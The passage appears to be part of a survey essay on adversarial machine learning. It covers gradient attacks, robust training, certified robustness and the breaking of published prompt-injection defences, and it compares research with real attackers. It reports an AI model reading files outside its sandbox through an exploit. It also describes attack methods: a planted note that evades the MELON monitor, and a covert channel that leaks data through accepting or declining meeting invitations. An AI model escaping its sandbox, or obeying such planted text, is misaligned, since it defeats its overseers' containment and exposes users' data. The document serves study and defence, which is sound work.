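In the same year, Biggio, Roli and others published a very similar search, but to find out whether malware writers could evade detectors. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had just reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past one detector, and they suspected that its nonlinear rule protected it. Biggio's group replaced guesswork with the gradient, a list of numbers that gives how fast the detector's score changes as each feature of the input changes. Following the gradient also worked against nonlinear rules, and Šrndić and Laskov soon used the method to evade PDF detectors of the kind they had thought safe.

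Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for the invisible changes that a reader can check by hand. Take a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It answers "panda" if the total is above zero and "gibbon" if it is below. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a certain picture scores 0.3. An attacker may change each input by up to 0.05. The attacker lowers the inputs that have positive weights and raises those that have negative weights, each by the full 0.05. The score then falls by

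1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5

and ends at −0.2, so the panda becomes a gibbon.

No single input has changed much, but all the changes push the score in the same direction. If their signs were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.016 (0.0005 × √1,000). A model can therefore be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker. The attacker can also move the score further when there are more inputs. With 100 inputs and the same weights, the attacker could move it by only 0.05. Even a small colour photograph has more than 100,000 inputs.

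Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method attacks a neural network by computing the gradient of the error once, then moving every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in whichever direction increases the error. With a maximum of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a network that read handwritten digits got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, although people could still read them easily. Training the network on such digits reduced its error rate on altered digits to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped.

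The same training lowered the error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, which the paper presents as a benefit in its own right. Later evidence counts against the explanation, at least for real networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* assumes that a network behaves like one linear model near a picture, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a picture to its altered version crosses many regions with different linear rules. Theorists still work on the original puzzle, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

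### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues described their training method as minimising the worst error that an attacker could cause. Aleksander Madry and colleagues later made the general form of this idea well known:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- x is an input and y its correct label, such as a photograph and the word "panda".
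- E is the average over all the pairs of x and y that the model is likely to meet. In practice, it is the average over the training data.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of that change. One common measure is the largest change to any pixel, another is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, and a third is the number of altered pixels.
- ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed.
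- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker chooses, for each input, the change within the budget that increases the loss most. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the average of those worst-case losses as small as possible.

In the panda example, the worst change can be calculated exactly. It lowers the score by ε times the total size of the weights, or 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so training has to push the scores of pandas above 0.5, not just above zero. For neural networks, finding the exact worst change is generally intractable. Researchers approximate it by taking many small steps along the gradient and bringing the picture back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. If this search misses the worst change, the model looks safer than it is, as happened with many published defences.

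This attacker can make any change within ε without penalty, but none beyond it. The 2004 spammer's limit of 20 words followed from the value of a delivered message, and it would have risen if spam had become more profitable. The choice of ε usually has no such basis. Goodfellow and colleagues did give one reason for a very small ε. An ordinary image file cannot record differences of less than 1/255 of the brightness range, so such differences should not affect a model's output. That argument does not extend to the ε of 0.25 in their digit experiments.

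The average in the formula also implicitly assumes that the attacker has to start from whichever input comes up and cannot pick an easier one.

### Why the perturbation budget spread

Once a researcher has chosen a way of measuring distance and a limit, ε, on how far a picture may be changed, nobody can dispute whether a given change is allowed. If ε is small enough, an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, so a program can check the model's answers against the original labels without anyone looking at the pictures. A student with a standard collection of pictures and one graphics processor could run the whole test without access to a product or permission from its owner. The result was a single number, accuracy under attack at a given ε, which let researchers rank defences from different laboratories in one table. The problem was also exact enough for mathematicians to prove things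 about it.

Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on adversarial examples in the two years before their survey. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found well over fifty papers that used nearly identical rules. They report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose this setting as a toy problem because it was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems.

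Ranking models at a single value of ε can mislead. The panda with a score of 0.3 is classified correctly at any budget below 0.03 (0.3 divided by 10) and misclassified at any budget above it. The model would look robust on this picture in a test at 0.02 but broken in a test at 0.05. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a rising budget, because the model that is more accurate at one budget can be less accurate at another. They also criticise searching for the smallest change that fools the model. That search suits a study of how sensitive a network is, but an attacker with a budget would use all of it to make the model confidently wrong.

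### Does the budget match a real attack?

Goodfellow was also among the five authors of *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, which argues that the standard rules match hardly any real security problem. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to submit, and looked for a realistic example of each kind:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can notice | None that they found compelling |
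| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that does not arouse suspicion | A television advertisement that gives a command to a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The pirate doesn't need to hide the changes, because viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border. The standard rules come closest to the top row, but even there the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images is a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet all the usual measures count it as a large change.

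Many papers justified their work with an altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs over.

An attacker can also submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes to inputs made models less accurate on unaltered ones, which made this attack easier. If a defence raises the error rate on unaltered inputs from 5% to 10%, the attacker needs about 10 attempts on average instead of 20.

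Gilmer and colleagues also tested Madry's defence, the leading one for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken when each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept each digit legible but altered the background as much as they liked, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the model, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the model.

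Researchers also criticized the assumption of white-box access. Gilmer and colleagues quote a warning from Huang's group that assuming an attacker who knows everything can make a threat model too pessimistic, and they add that a social network might ban someone after the first forbidden upload.

The argument for keeping the small-change test is that it is easier than defending against a less restricted attacker. An attacker with more freedom can still make small changes, so a model that fails against the weaker attacker will also fail against the stronger one. In the formula, enlarging the set of permitted changes cannot reduce the maximum. On this view, nobody should trust a model with harder problems until it passes the easy test. Gilmer and colleagues themselves grant that errors found this way are worth removing, and Goodfellow added a note defending work on small changes as basic research.

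Failing the test shows a weakness in the model, though perhaps not in a product where a guard or a second check would catch the mistake. Passing it is only weak evidence that the model would resist a stronger attacker, as the digit experiment showed. The argument therefore supports the test as a minimum requirement, but gives much less support to ranking a model with 60% accuracy at some ε as more secure than one with 50%.

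Goodfellow disagreed with the other authors about ordinary errors. He thought the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less than whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error in a single step. He also thought that how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness should depend on how often attackers turn up. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a model hardened against small changes was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers limited to such changes were present at least 7.1% of the time. Spammers easily account for that share of email, although they do not keep to small changes. It is hard to believe that attackers alter that share of road signs.

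### Attackers who write text

With language models, the symbols ε and y in the formula lose their clear meaning. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) compare the older research with work on language models and find that the newer work has no agreed limit on the attacker's changes. A user who wants a forbidden answer can type anything. Distance between texts is also a poor guide to meaning. Inserting "not" can reverse a request, while rewriting the whole request may leave its meaning intact. In 2024 researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models.

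A language model's reply has no single correct label. The model can refuse, comply fully, or agree cheerfully and then give useless advice, and human raters disagree about which replies are harmful. Early studies searched replies for set phrases. Later ones mostly used another language model as the judge, and some of those judges did only slightly better than guessing. Schwinn and colleagues object to benchmarks that count word-for-word copying of copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, because some developers never trained their models to avoid it. An attack success rate from such a benchmark depends on both the model's resistance to attack and its developer's choice of rules.

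Searching for the worst input also became harder with text, because an attacker can change a pixel's value by 0.05 but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts just 20 tokens long. The automated attacks of 2023 and 2024 often failed even against models without special defences, and people who wrote jailbreaks by hand did better.

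Image researchers could check their tests by letting the attacker change the image without limit. Such an attacker should always succeed, because they can replace the panda with a real gibbon, so if a defence appeared to survive, the test was faulty. Researchers attacking language models with automated searches lack this check, because when an unlimited attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may be poor.

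White-box access also became less common, because many researchers wanted results for the commercial models that people use. Researchers can query those models only through an interface, and developers can change the models at any time. If an attack stops working, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has improved the model or added a filter in front of it.

In 2025, Rando and colleagues independently reached the same diagnosis as Schwinn and colleagues, who recommend returning to small, exact problems. For example, a developer could train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a certain hidden phrase. The attacker would try to get the key, and a program could check the result. This is a return to Goodfellow's toy problem, and it is open to the objection that Gilmer and colleagues raised. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers face whole products, with filters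 and monitoring around the model, and may find a route that the simplified test leaves out. They also think the move to text helps defenders, because a filter can recognise the meaning of a harmful request, whereas earlier detectors had to find faint noise in a picture and mostly failed.

Attacks on agents can be easier to score than jailbreaks, because an action either happens or does not. In the public challenge to hijack an email assistant, a program could check each attempt without judging whether any reply was harmful. The attackers had no perturbation budget. Like the spammers of 2004, they could write any message that got past the filter and had the intended effect.

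## How does each field decide that a defence works?

The organisers of the email challenge could count every successful hijack, but they could not use that count to predict how many would succeed against the same defences a month later, after attackers had studied them. An argument about the design avoids that problem but has others.

### Arguments and scores

An assurance argument, like the one for a monitor on the email assistant's sending tool, combines a policy, a mechanism and some assumptions. A critic would look for a false assumption. For instance, the assistant might have a calendar tool that also sends messages and that the monitor does not check. One such route invalidates the argument, however many hostile emails the monitor has blocked.

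Suppose a tester sends the assistant 300 hostile emails and none of them works. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of no successes in 300 independent tries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. (As a rule of thumb, no successes in *n* tries puts the rate below about 3/*n*.) But this holds only for emails of the kind the tester sent, so the tester can't conclude that the assistant is secure, even though a successful email would have shown that it wasn't.

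### Defences that passed their own tests

In image recognition, such tests missed a great deal. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main venues. These were the defences that were claimed to resist an attacker with white-box access but had no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the perturbation budget each paper had set. Without any additional adversarial training, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy, two to 5% and 9%, and the last to 55%.

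The defence hides the gradient without removing the error. The panda classifier from the previous section has 1,000 inputs, weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a score of 0.3. Suppose the defender rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 before the model receives it. A tiny change to an input now usually has no effect, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack program fails. The defender concludes that the model is robust.

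But rounding changes each input only slightly, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding and then apply the full change of 0.05 to the real system. About half of the inputs cross a rounding boundary and move by 0.1, while the others don't change, so the average shift is still 0.05. The score drops by about 0.5, as before, and the system classifies the panda as a gibbon.

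Athalye and colleagues used this method on defences that clean up a picture before classifying it. When a defence altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They also listed symptoms of a blocked search. For example, an attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single large step, and an attacker who can see inside the model should do better than one who can't. If the weaker attack does better, something is wrong with the test. Madry's team had checked its adversarial training for all these symptoms, and its claims held up. Its model kept 47% accuracy on small photographs when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031.

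The obvious remedy was for researchers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke them all. Most were no more robust than an undefended model.

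The team needed no new techniques to do this. Many of the original papers had reused an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that could peak while the model still gave the right answer, so even a perfect search would have failed. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

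They had chosen the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many defences of the period would have failed. But they reported every defence on their original list. The designers of all but one acknowledged the attacks, and the designers of the remaining one did not reply.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that testing got worse when the field moved on to language models, because many papers test a defence on a fixed list of jailbreaks or injections that once worked on some older model. The team, whose members came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, took twelve published defences and attacked each with methods chosen to suit it. In each automated attack, a program proposes some texts, scores how close each comes to succeeding, and repeats the process with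 variations on the best. The success rate was above 90% against most of the twelve defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates close to zero.

The twelve fall into four groups:

| Type of defence | How one example works | Success rate of an adaptive attack on it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
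| Training on known attacks | Meta SecAlign learns from examples to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Filters | PIGuard classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON runs the agent a second time and compares its actions | 95% |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, and the successful attacks on it exploited that request. One attack presented the malicious action as a validation step that the system had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the request did not lead the model to skip the step.

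MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON raises an alarm because the call probably came from planted text. The attack search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it worked. When given that information, the search soon found texts with a note asking automated systems to ignore the instructions above if they were only summarising. The agent then made the malicious call only in the original run, and the attack's success rate rose to 95%.

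Meta SecAlign's 96% compares with only 2% for fixed attacks on the same benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used. The main difference between those two tests was the attacker. The figure for the replayed emails from the public challenge, which involved a different task, was 32%.

The team also invited people to attack the defences, and more than 500 took part. On a subset of the tests, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This fits experience in computer security, where experts have always found the best attacks by hand with some help from tools. Image recognition was the exception, because a program that needed little computation could outdo any person. Nasr and colleagues think that researchers kept relying on such programs when they turned to language models, where this approach no longer suits the problem.

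These tests follow the cryptographer's standard, in which the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. The attack program even received the confidence scores of the filters it was attacking. The team tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A defence therefore counts as broken even if the attacker has to run a cluster of processors for a day, although someone using an attack tree might judge it well worth having. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters as a limited measure that stops unsophisticated attackers.

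Nicholas Carlini worked on all three studies and Florian Tramèr on two, so the studies reflect one group's idea of a proper test. That matters less than it would for most research, because anyone who doubts that an attack works can check by running it.

### Certified robustness

Machine learning also has its own tradition of proof. A certified defence comes with a calculation showing that no change to a given input within the budget can alter the model's answer. Athalye and colleagues left two such defences out of their study.

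The panda classifier is easy to certify, because its limit of 0.03 follows from simple arithmetic. Deep networks rarely allow such an exact calculation, and quicker ones tend to give very cautious answers. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published an influential way round the problem, known as randomised smoothing. It certifies the result of a vote instead of the network's own answer:

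1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each one, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the network label every copy, and answer with the most common label.
3. If a share *p* of the copies, more than half, get the label "panda", the vote cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the picture has a straight-line length below R = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

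An attacker who alters the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The shifted cloud overlaps the old one, so it must still contain many copies that the network calls pandas. A change of length *r* can lower the share of panda votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ) at worst, which is above one half whenever *r* is below R. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A change of length 0.5 could then reduce the vote to no lower than 91%.

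This proof works for any network, however large or poorly understood, and for any method the attacker uses to find the change. But the certified region is small. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them moves each by 0.003, which is less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. The certificate usually doesn't even cover shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel.

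A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a confident mistake, such as labelling a gibbon a panda, can be certified too. Each certificate applies to a single picture. Researchers usually report the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and with a large enough R, which is again an average over pictures that no attacker chose. The defender also has to estimate *p* from a finite number of copies, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

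Certified robustness has the same form as an assurance argument. The policy is that the label must not change, the mechanism is the vote, and the assumption is that the attacker's change is shorter than R. This assumption is the weak point because the defender can't enforce it, whereas a developer can route every outgoing message through a monitor. Cryptographers also make an assumption about the attacker, that their computing power is limited, but they have good reasons to believe it.

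### A hundred tries

Attackers who fail can often try again. If each try works with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The probability passes 50% after 69 tries and 99% after 459.

Tries are rarely independent in practice. An average success rate of 1% could mean that each of 100 assistants fails on 1% of tries, or that one assistant always fails and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks an assistant at random and tries it 100 times succeeds 63% of the time in the first situation and 1% of the time in the second, with mixed cases in between. For an attacker who doesn't learn, differences between targets with the same average can only lower the chance of success, because the formula is concave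 in *p*.

Published figures fit this pattern. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100, so some targets were evidently much harder than others.

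Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose the first try works 1% of the time and each failure teaches the attacker enough to add one percentage point to the next. The chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is then 43%, compared with just under 10% if every try had stayed at 1%. An attacker who can rehearse on another copy of the same model can do all this learning in private and send the victim only the text that works.

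Lockouts help the defender. If each failed try carries a probability *d* of shutting the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

no matter how long the attacker persists. With *p* at 1% and *d* at 10%, that is about 9%, while an attacker who never gets caught will succeed eventually. Per-try success rates alone are therefore not enough to work out the risk. A company would also need to know how much its targets differ, whether attackers can rehearse, and how often somebody notices a failed attempt.

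### Has robustness improved?

Some of the same researchers doubt that the field is advancing. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that even the toy problem of defending against small changes to pictures remains largely unsolved after a decade. They argue that language models made the problems harder in three ways, and their reasons overlap with those of Schwinn and colleagues.

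Security problems are harder to define for language models than they were for image classifiers, partly because the attacker has become more powerful. Someone attacking an image classifier could only alter the picture. Some researchers now want defences to hold even if the attacker retrains the model. Nobody would have asked that of an image classifier, since the attacker could train it to give wrong answers. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. For example, if a user types out harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the user learns nothing new when it complies.

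Text attacks are harder to defend against because adversarial training needs a reliable way to find the worst input, and a certificate of robustness needs a limited set of changes an attacker can make. Neither is available for text, so developers mostly train against known attacks or add filters.

The third difficulty is evaluation. When a language model judges whether replies are harmful, a defence that filters replies with a similar model can score almost perfectly because both models miss the same harmful replies. A model that refuses every request also gets a perfect safety score, so testers must also measure usefulness, and people disagree about how to do that for a general-purpose assistant.

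Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved. Developers have since published results that bear on both claims.

The average has improved a lot. In September 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1, including a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 prompt injections in 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% against Claude Opus 5, released in July, and 9.2% against the best model from another developer. Most other models were between 24% and 53%. In Anthropic's earlier tests of agents that use a web browser, the success rate without extra safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5.

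Jailbreaks have become harder as well. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a June 2026 study by the AI Security Lab at AI4I, tested four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising the wording alone almost never worked. The strongest attack, which generates a tree of variations and develops the promising ones further, succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests.

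For the worst case, the most useful results come from Anthropic's tests of coding agents. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then gave it 200 tries at each of the same scenarios against newer ones. It later built a stronger attacker by training for longer on more varied attacks. The results without additional safeguards were:

| Model | First attacker: successful tries | First attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: successful tries | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
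|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker and less robust against the second, so a buyer who saw only one test could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's detectors for injected text, which inspect what the tools return before the model acts on it, cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 to 12.8% of tries. The attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once.

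Every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 figures came through an older model, Opus 4.8. A separate classifier, meant to prevent misuse for hacking, was sending it about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success, which by the rule of thumb above would put its own attack success rate below about 0.1%. But the classifier did not pick those requests at random, and it may have sent the most dangerous ones to Opus 4.8. The test does establish that one safeguard had made another kind of attack easier, which nobody could have learned by testing Fable 5.1 alone.

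Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test. Real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment, and repeated attempts make detection more likely, so the results can overstate the risk. Trusting a result of zero successful attacks is the opposite error. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. Seven months later, a stronger attacker was breaking newer models in almost every coding scenario.

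OpenAI has partly filled the gap in adversarial training by training a language model called GPT-Red to attack other models, then training GPT-5.6 against it. This puts the search for bad inputs inside the training loop, as in Madry's formula. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 became much more robust to prompt injection, while its earlier models are highly vulnerable to GPT-Red. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted low failure rates for attacks made directly through the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which is how a stranger would reach the email assistant.

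Rando and colleagues are therefore still mostly right about the worst case, at least for attackers who can practise beforehand, but their title overstates it. Attacks that once worked on the first or second try now often need many attempts or a specially trained attacker. This is a real gain in an attack tree because it makes the route harder to use, but it isn't a guarantee, as developers have begun to acknowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning concerns tests of the model's own conduct, but it applies equally to tests with an attacker.

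### Harms outside the policy

Proofs fail in a different way, because a proof can be correct while the policy it proves leaves out a way to leak information. Suppose a developer proves that the email assistant never sends an email to an outside address without the owner's approval. The assistant may also accept or decline meeting invitations, which the policy does not mention. A stranger sends 20 invitations and a planted text. The text tells the assistant to write the profit forecast, in thousands, as a binary number, then accept the first invitation if the first digit is 1 or decline it if the digit is 0, and so on through the list. Twenty answers can convey any whole number up to about a million, so the stranger learns the forecast without the assistant violating the policy.

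The developer can add invitations to the policy once somebody thinks of them. Other harms are harder to put into a rule. The assistant might delete the only copy of the forecast, or book an expensive hotel because the hotel's own web page recommended it. The owner may want some files deleted and some hotels booked, so a ban would be too broad. A narrower rule would have to define a bad recommendation.

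Automated tests also miss some failures, because a checking program counts only those its author described. People who look at what a system did can notice others. While testing Fable 5.1 in 2026, one of Anthropic's outside partners saw it read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic's own evaluations had not caught this. The partner investigated and found that Fable 5, which was already in public use, had used the same exploit.

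## Why did attack research on machine learning stay apart from security practice?

In nearly all the tests so far, the attackers were researchers, volunteers or programs. Criminals had also been attacking machine learning systems for years, mostly with cruder methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared what criminals did with what researchers studied. Several of its authors worked at companies that run such systems, including Meta and Norton, so they could describe products that most academics never see from the inside.

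### Inside deployed products

Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link on Facebook. In a typical research paper, the spammer alters the picture, sends it to a classifier, sees whether the classifier blocks it and tries again. At Facebook, the post had to get through four layers of checks:

1. **Automation.** Is a program making the request? This layer stops anyone who sends many trial pictures in a short time, as most black-box attacks do.
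2. **Access.** Did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
3. **Activity.** Does the account behave like an ordinary user, judging by its contacts, its speed and the mix of things it does?
4. **Application.** Is the content itself forbidden? The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack belong to this last layer.

Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them. Another component then decides whether to ban the account, delete the post, ask for proof that the user is human or wait, so the same picture can get different responses at different times. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly fake may get a lower limit on how often it can post.

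The first three layers work because spammers are trying to make money. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one post in 10,000 sells a pair of fake sunglasses at a profit of $20. Each post is then worth a fifth of a cent, so the spammer has to post in bulk, which looks nothing like normal use. A spammer who spent an hour perfecting one picture might fool the classifier but would lose money. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that careful, low-volume spammers are harder to catch, but think it is acceptable for the activity layer to miss them because they are rare. They don't report how much spam gets through all four layers, so their account is better evidence of how spammers work than of how well Facebook stops them.

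Evtimov and colleagues had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. Many of the flaws they found were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if the first model in a chain failed to reject an invalid input, the later models received an input outside their normal range, and their odd behaviour gave an attacker clues about the system, a problem that making each model more accurate would not have fixed.

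Repairs were also slow because some code depended on a model's outputs following a particular pattern. Engineers had to run the old model alongside its replacement until the replacement had produced enough data, and the old model's weaknesses remained in the meantime. Evtimov and colleagues did this work at Microsoft and didn't name the product or give the number of flaws, so outsiders can't judge how typical the case was.

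### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples made by real criminals. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then studied a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. The detector checks a screenshot of each page for logos, login forms and other signs. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 that it could not confidently classify to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others were hard to classify only because they looked unlike the detector's training data, for instance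 because a company had a new logo.

The 100 suspicious pages used these tricks:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
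| Masking | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used some of these tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires any knowledge of the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues could not prove how the phishers had made the pages. An attacker who computes gradients and one who guesses well can produce similar results, and the researchers could be certain only by asking the phishers. All 100 pages also came from cases in which the detector was unsure. A skilled attacker would try to make the detector confidently accept a phishing page, and such a page would never have reached the analysts. The logs are therefore good evidence that simple tricks were common and sometimes worked, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks were rare.

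### A contest scored by queries

Researchers often measure the cost of a black-box attack by the number of queries, meaning inputs that the attacker sends to the model. A 2021 contest showed how misleading this can be. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code of each so that it looked the same but got past seven detectors. They had 42 days and as many attempts as they wanted, but queries decided the ranking among teams with equal scores. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors:

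| Rank | Queries | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Finished on day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, finished on day 42 |

The winning attack used about half as many queries as the third-place attack, but it may have taken far more working time. If the two winners worked all 42 days, they put in 84 person-days, compared with 12 for the person who came third. The real difference may be smaller, since nobody recorded when the winners were working and they submitted nothing until day 31.

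The scoring also changed how people attacked. The winners said they had considered an automated attack that uses many queries, but dropped it when they saw how few queries the leader had needed. A criminal who pays nothing per query and doesn't risk a lockout would probably prefer the automated attack.

In a similar contest for malware in 2020, the best defence stopped 77% of the altered programs that attackers submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector, mainly by hiding each one inside another program.

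### What the papers studied

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% ran their tests on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions, 20% included an experiment on a deployed system, and 27% never mentioned costs.

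Some of the papers did look beyond the model. Xiao and colleagues, for example, exploited the software that shrinks a picture before a classifier sees it. They made pictures that showed something different when shrunk. The classifier labelled the small picture correctly, but the attack still succeeded because a person looking at the original would have seen something else.

Even researchers used the vocabulary inconsistently. Two papers differed on whether a "white-box" attacker knew the training data, and a third used "grey-box" for an attacker with almost the same knowledge. Security staff were puzzled when Apruzzese and colleagues asked them whether the attacks on their systems were "adversarial", because every attack has an adversary.

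### What companies worried about

The first large set of interviews came from a team at Microsoft. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, spoke to 28 organisations and tried to interview both a machine learning developer and a person responsible for security at each. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. (The introduction to the same paper puts this at 25 out of 28.)

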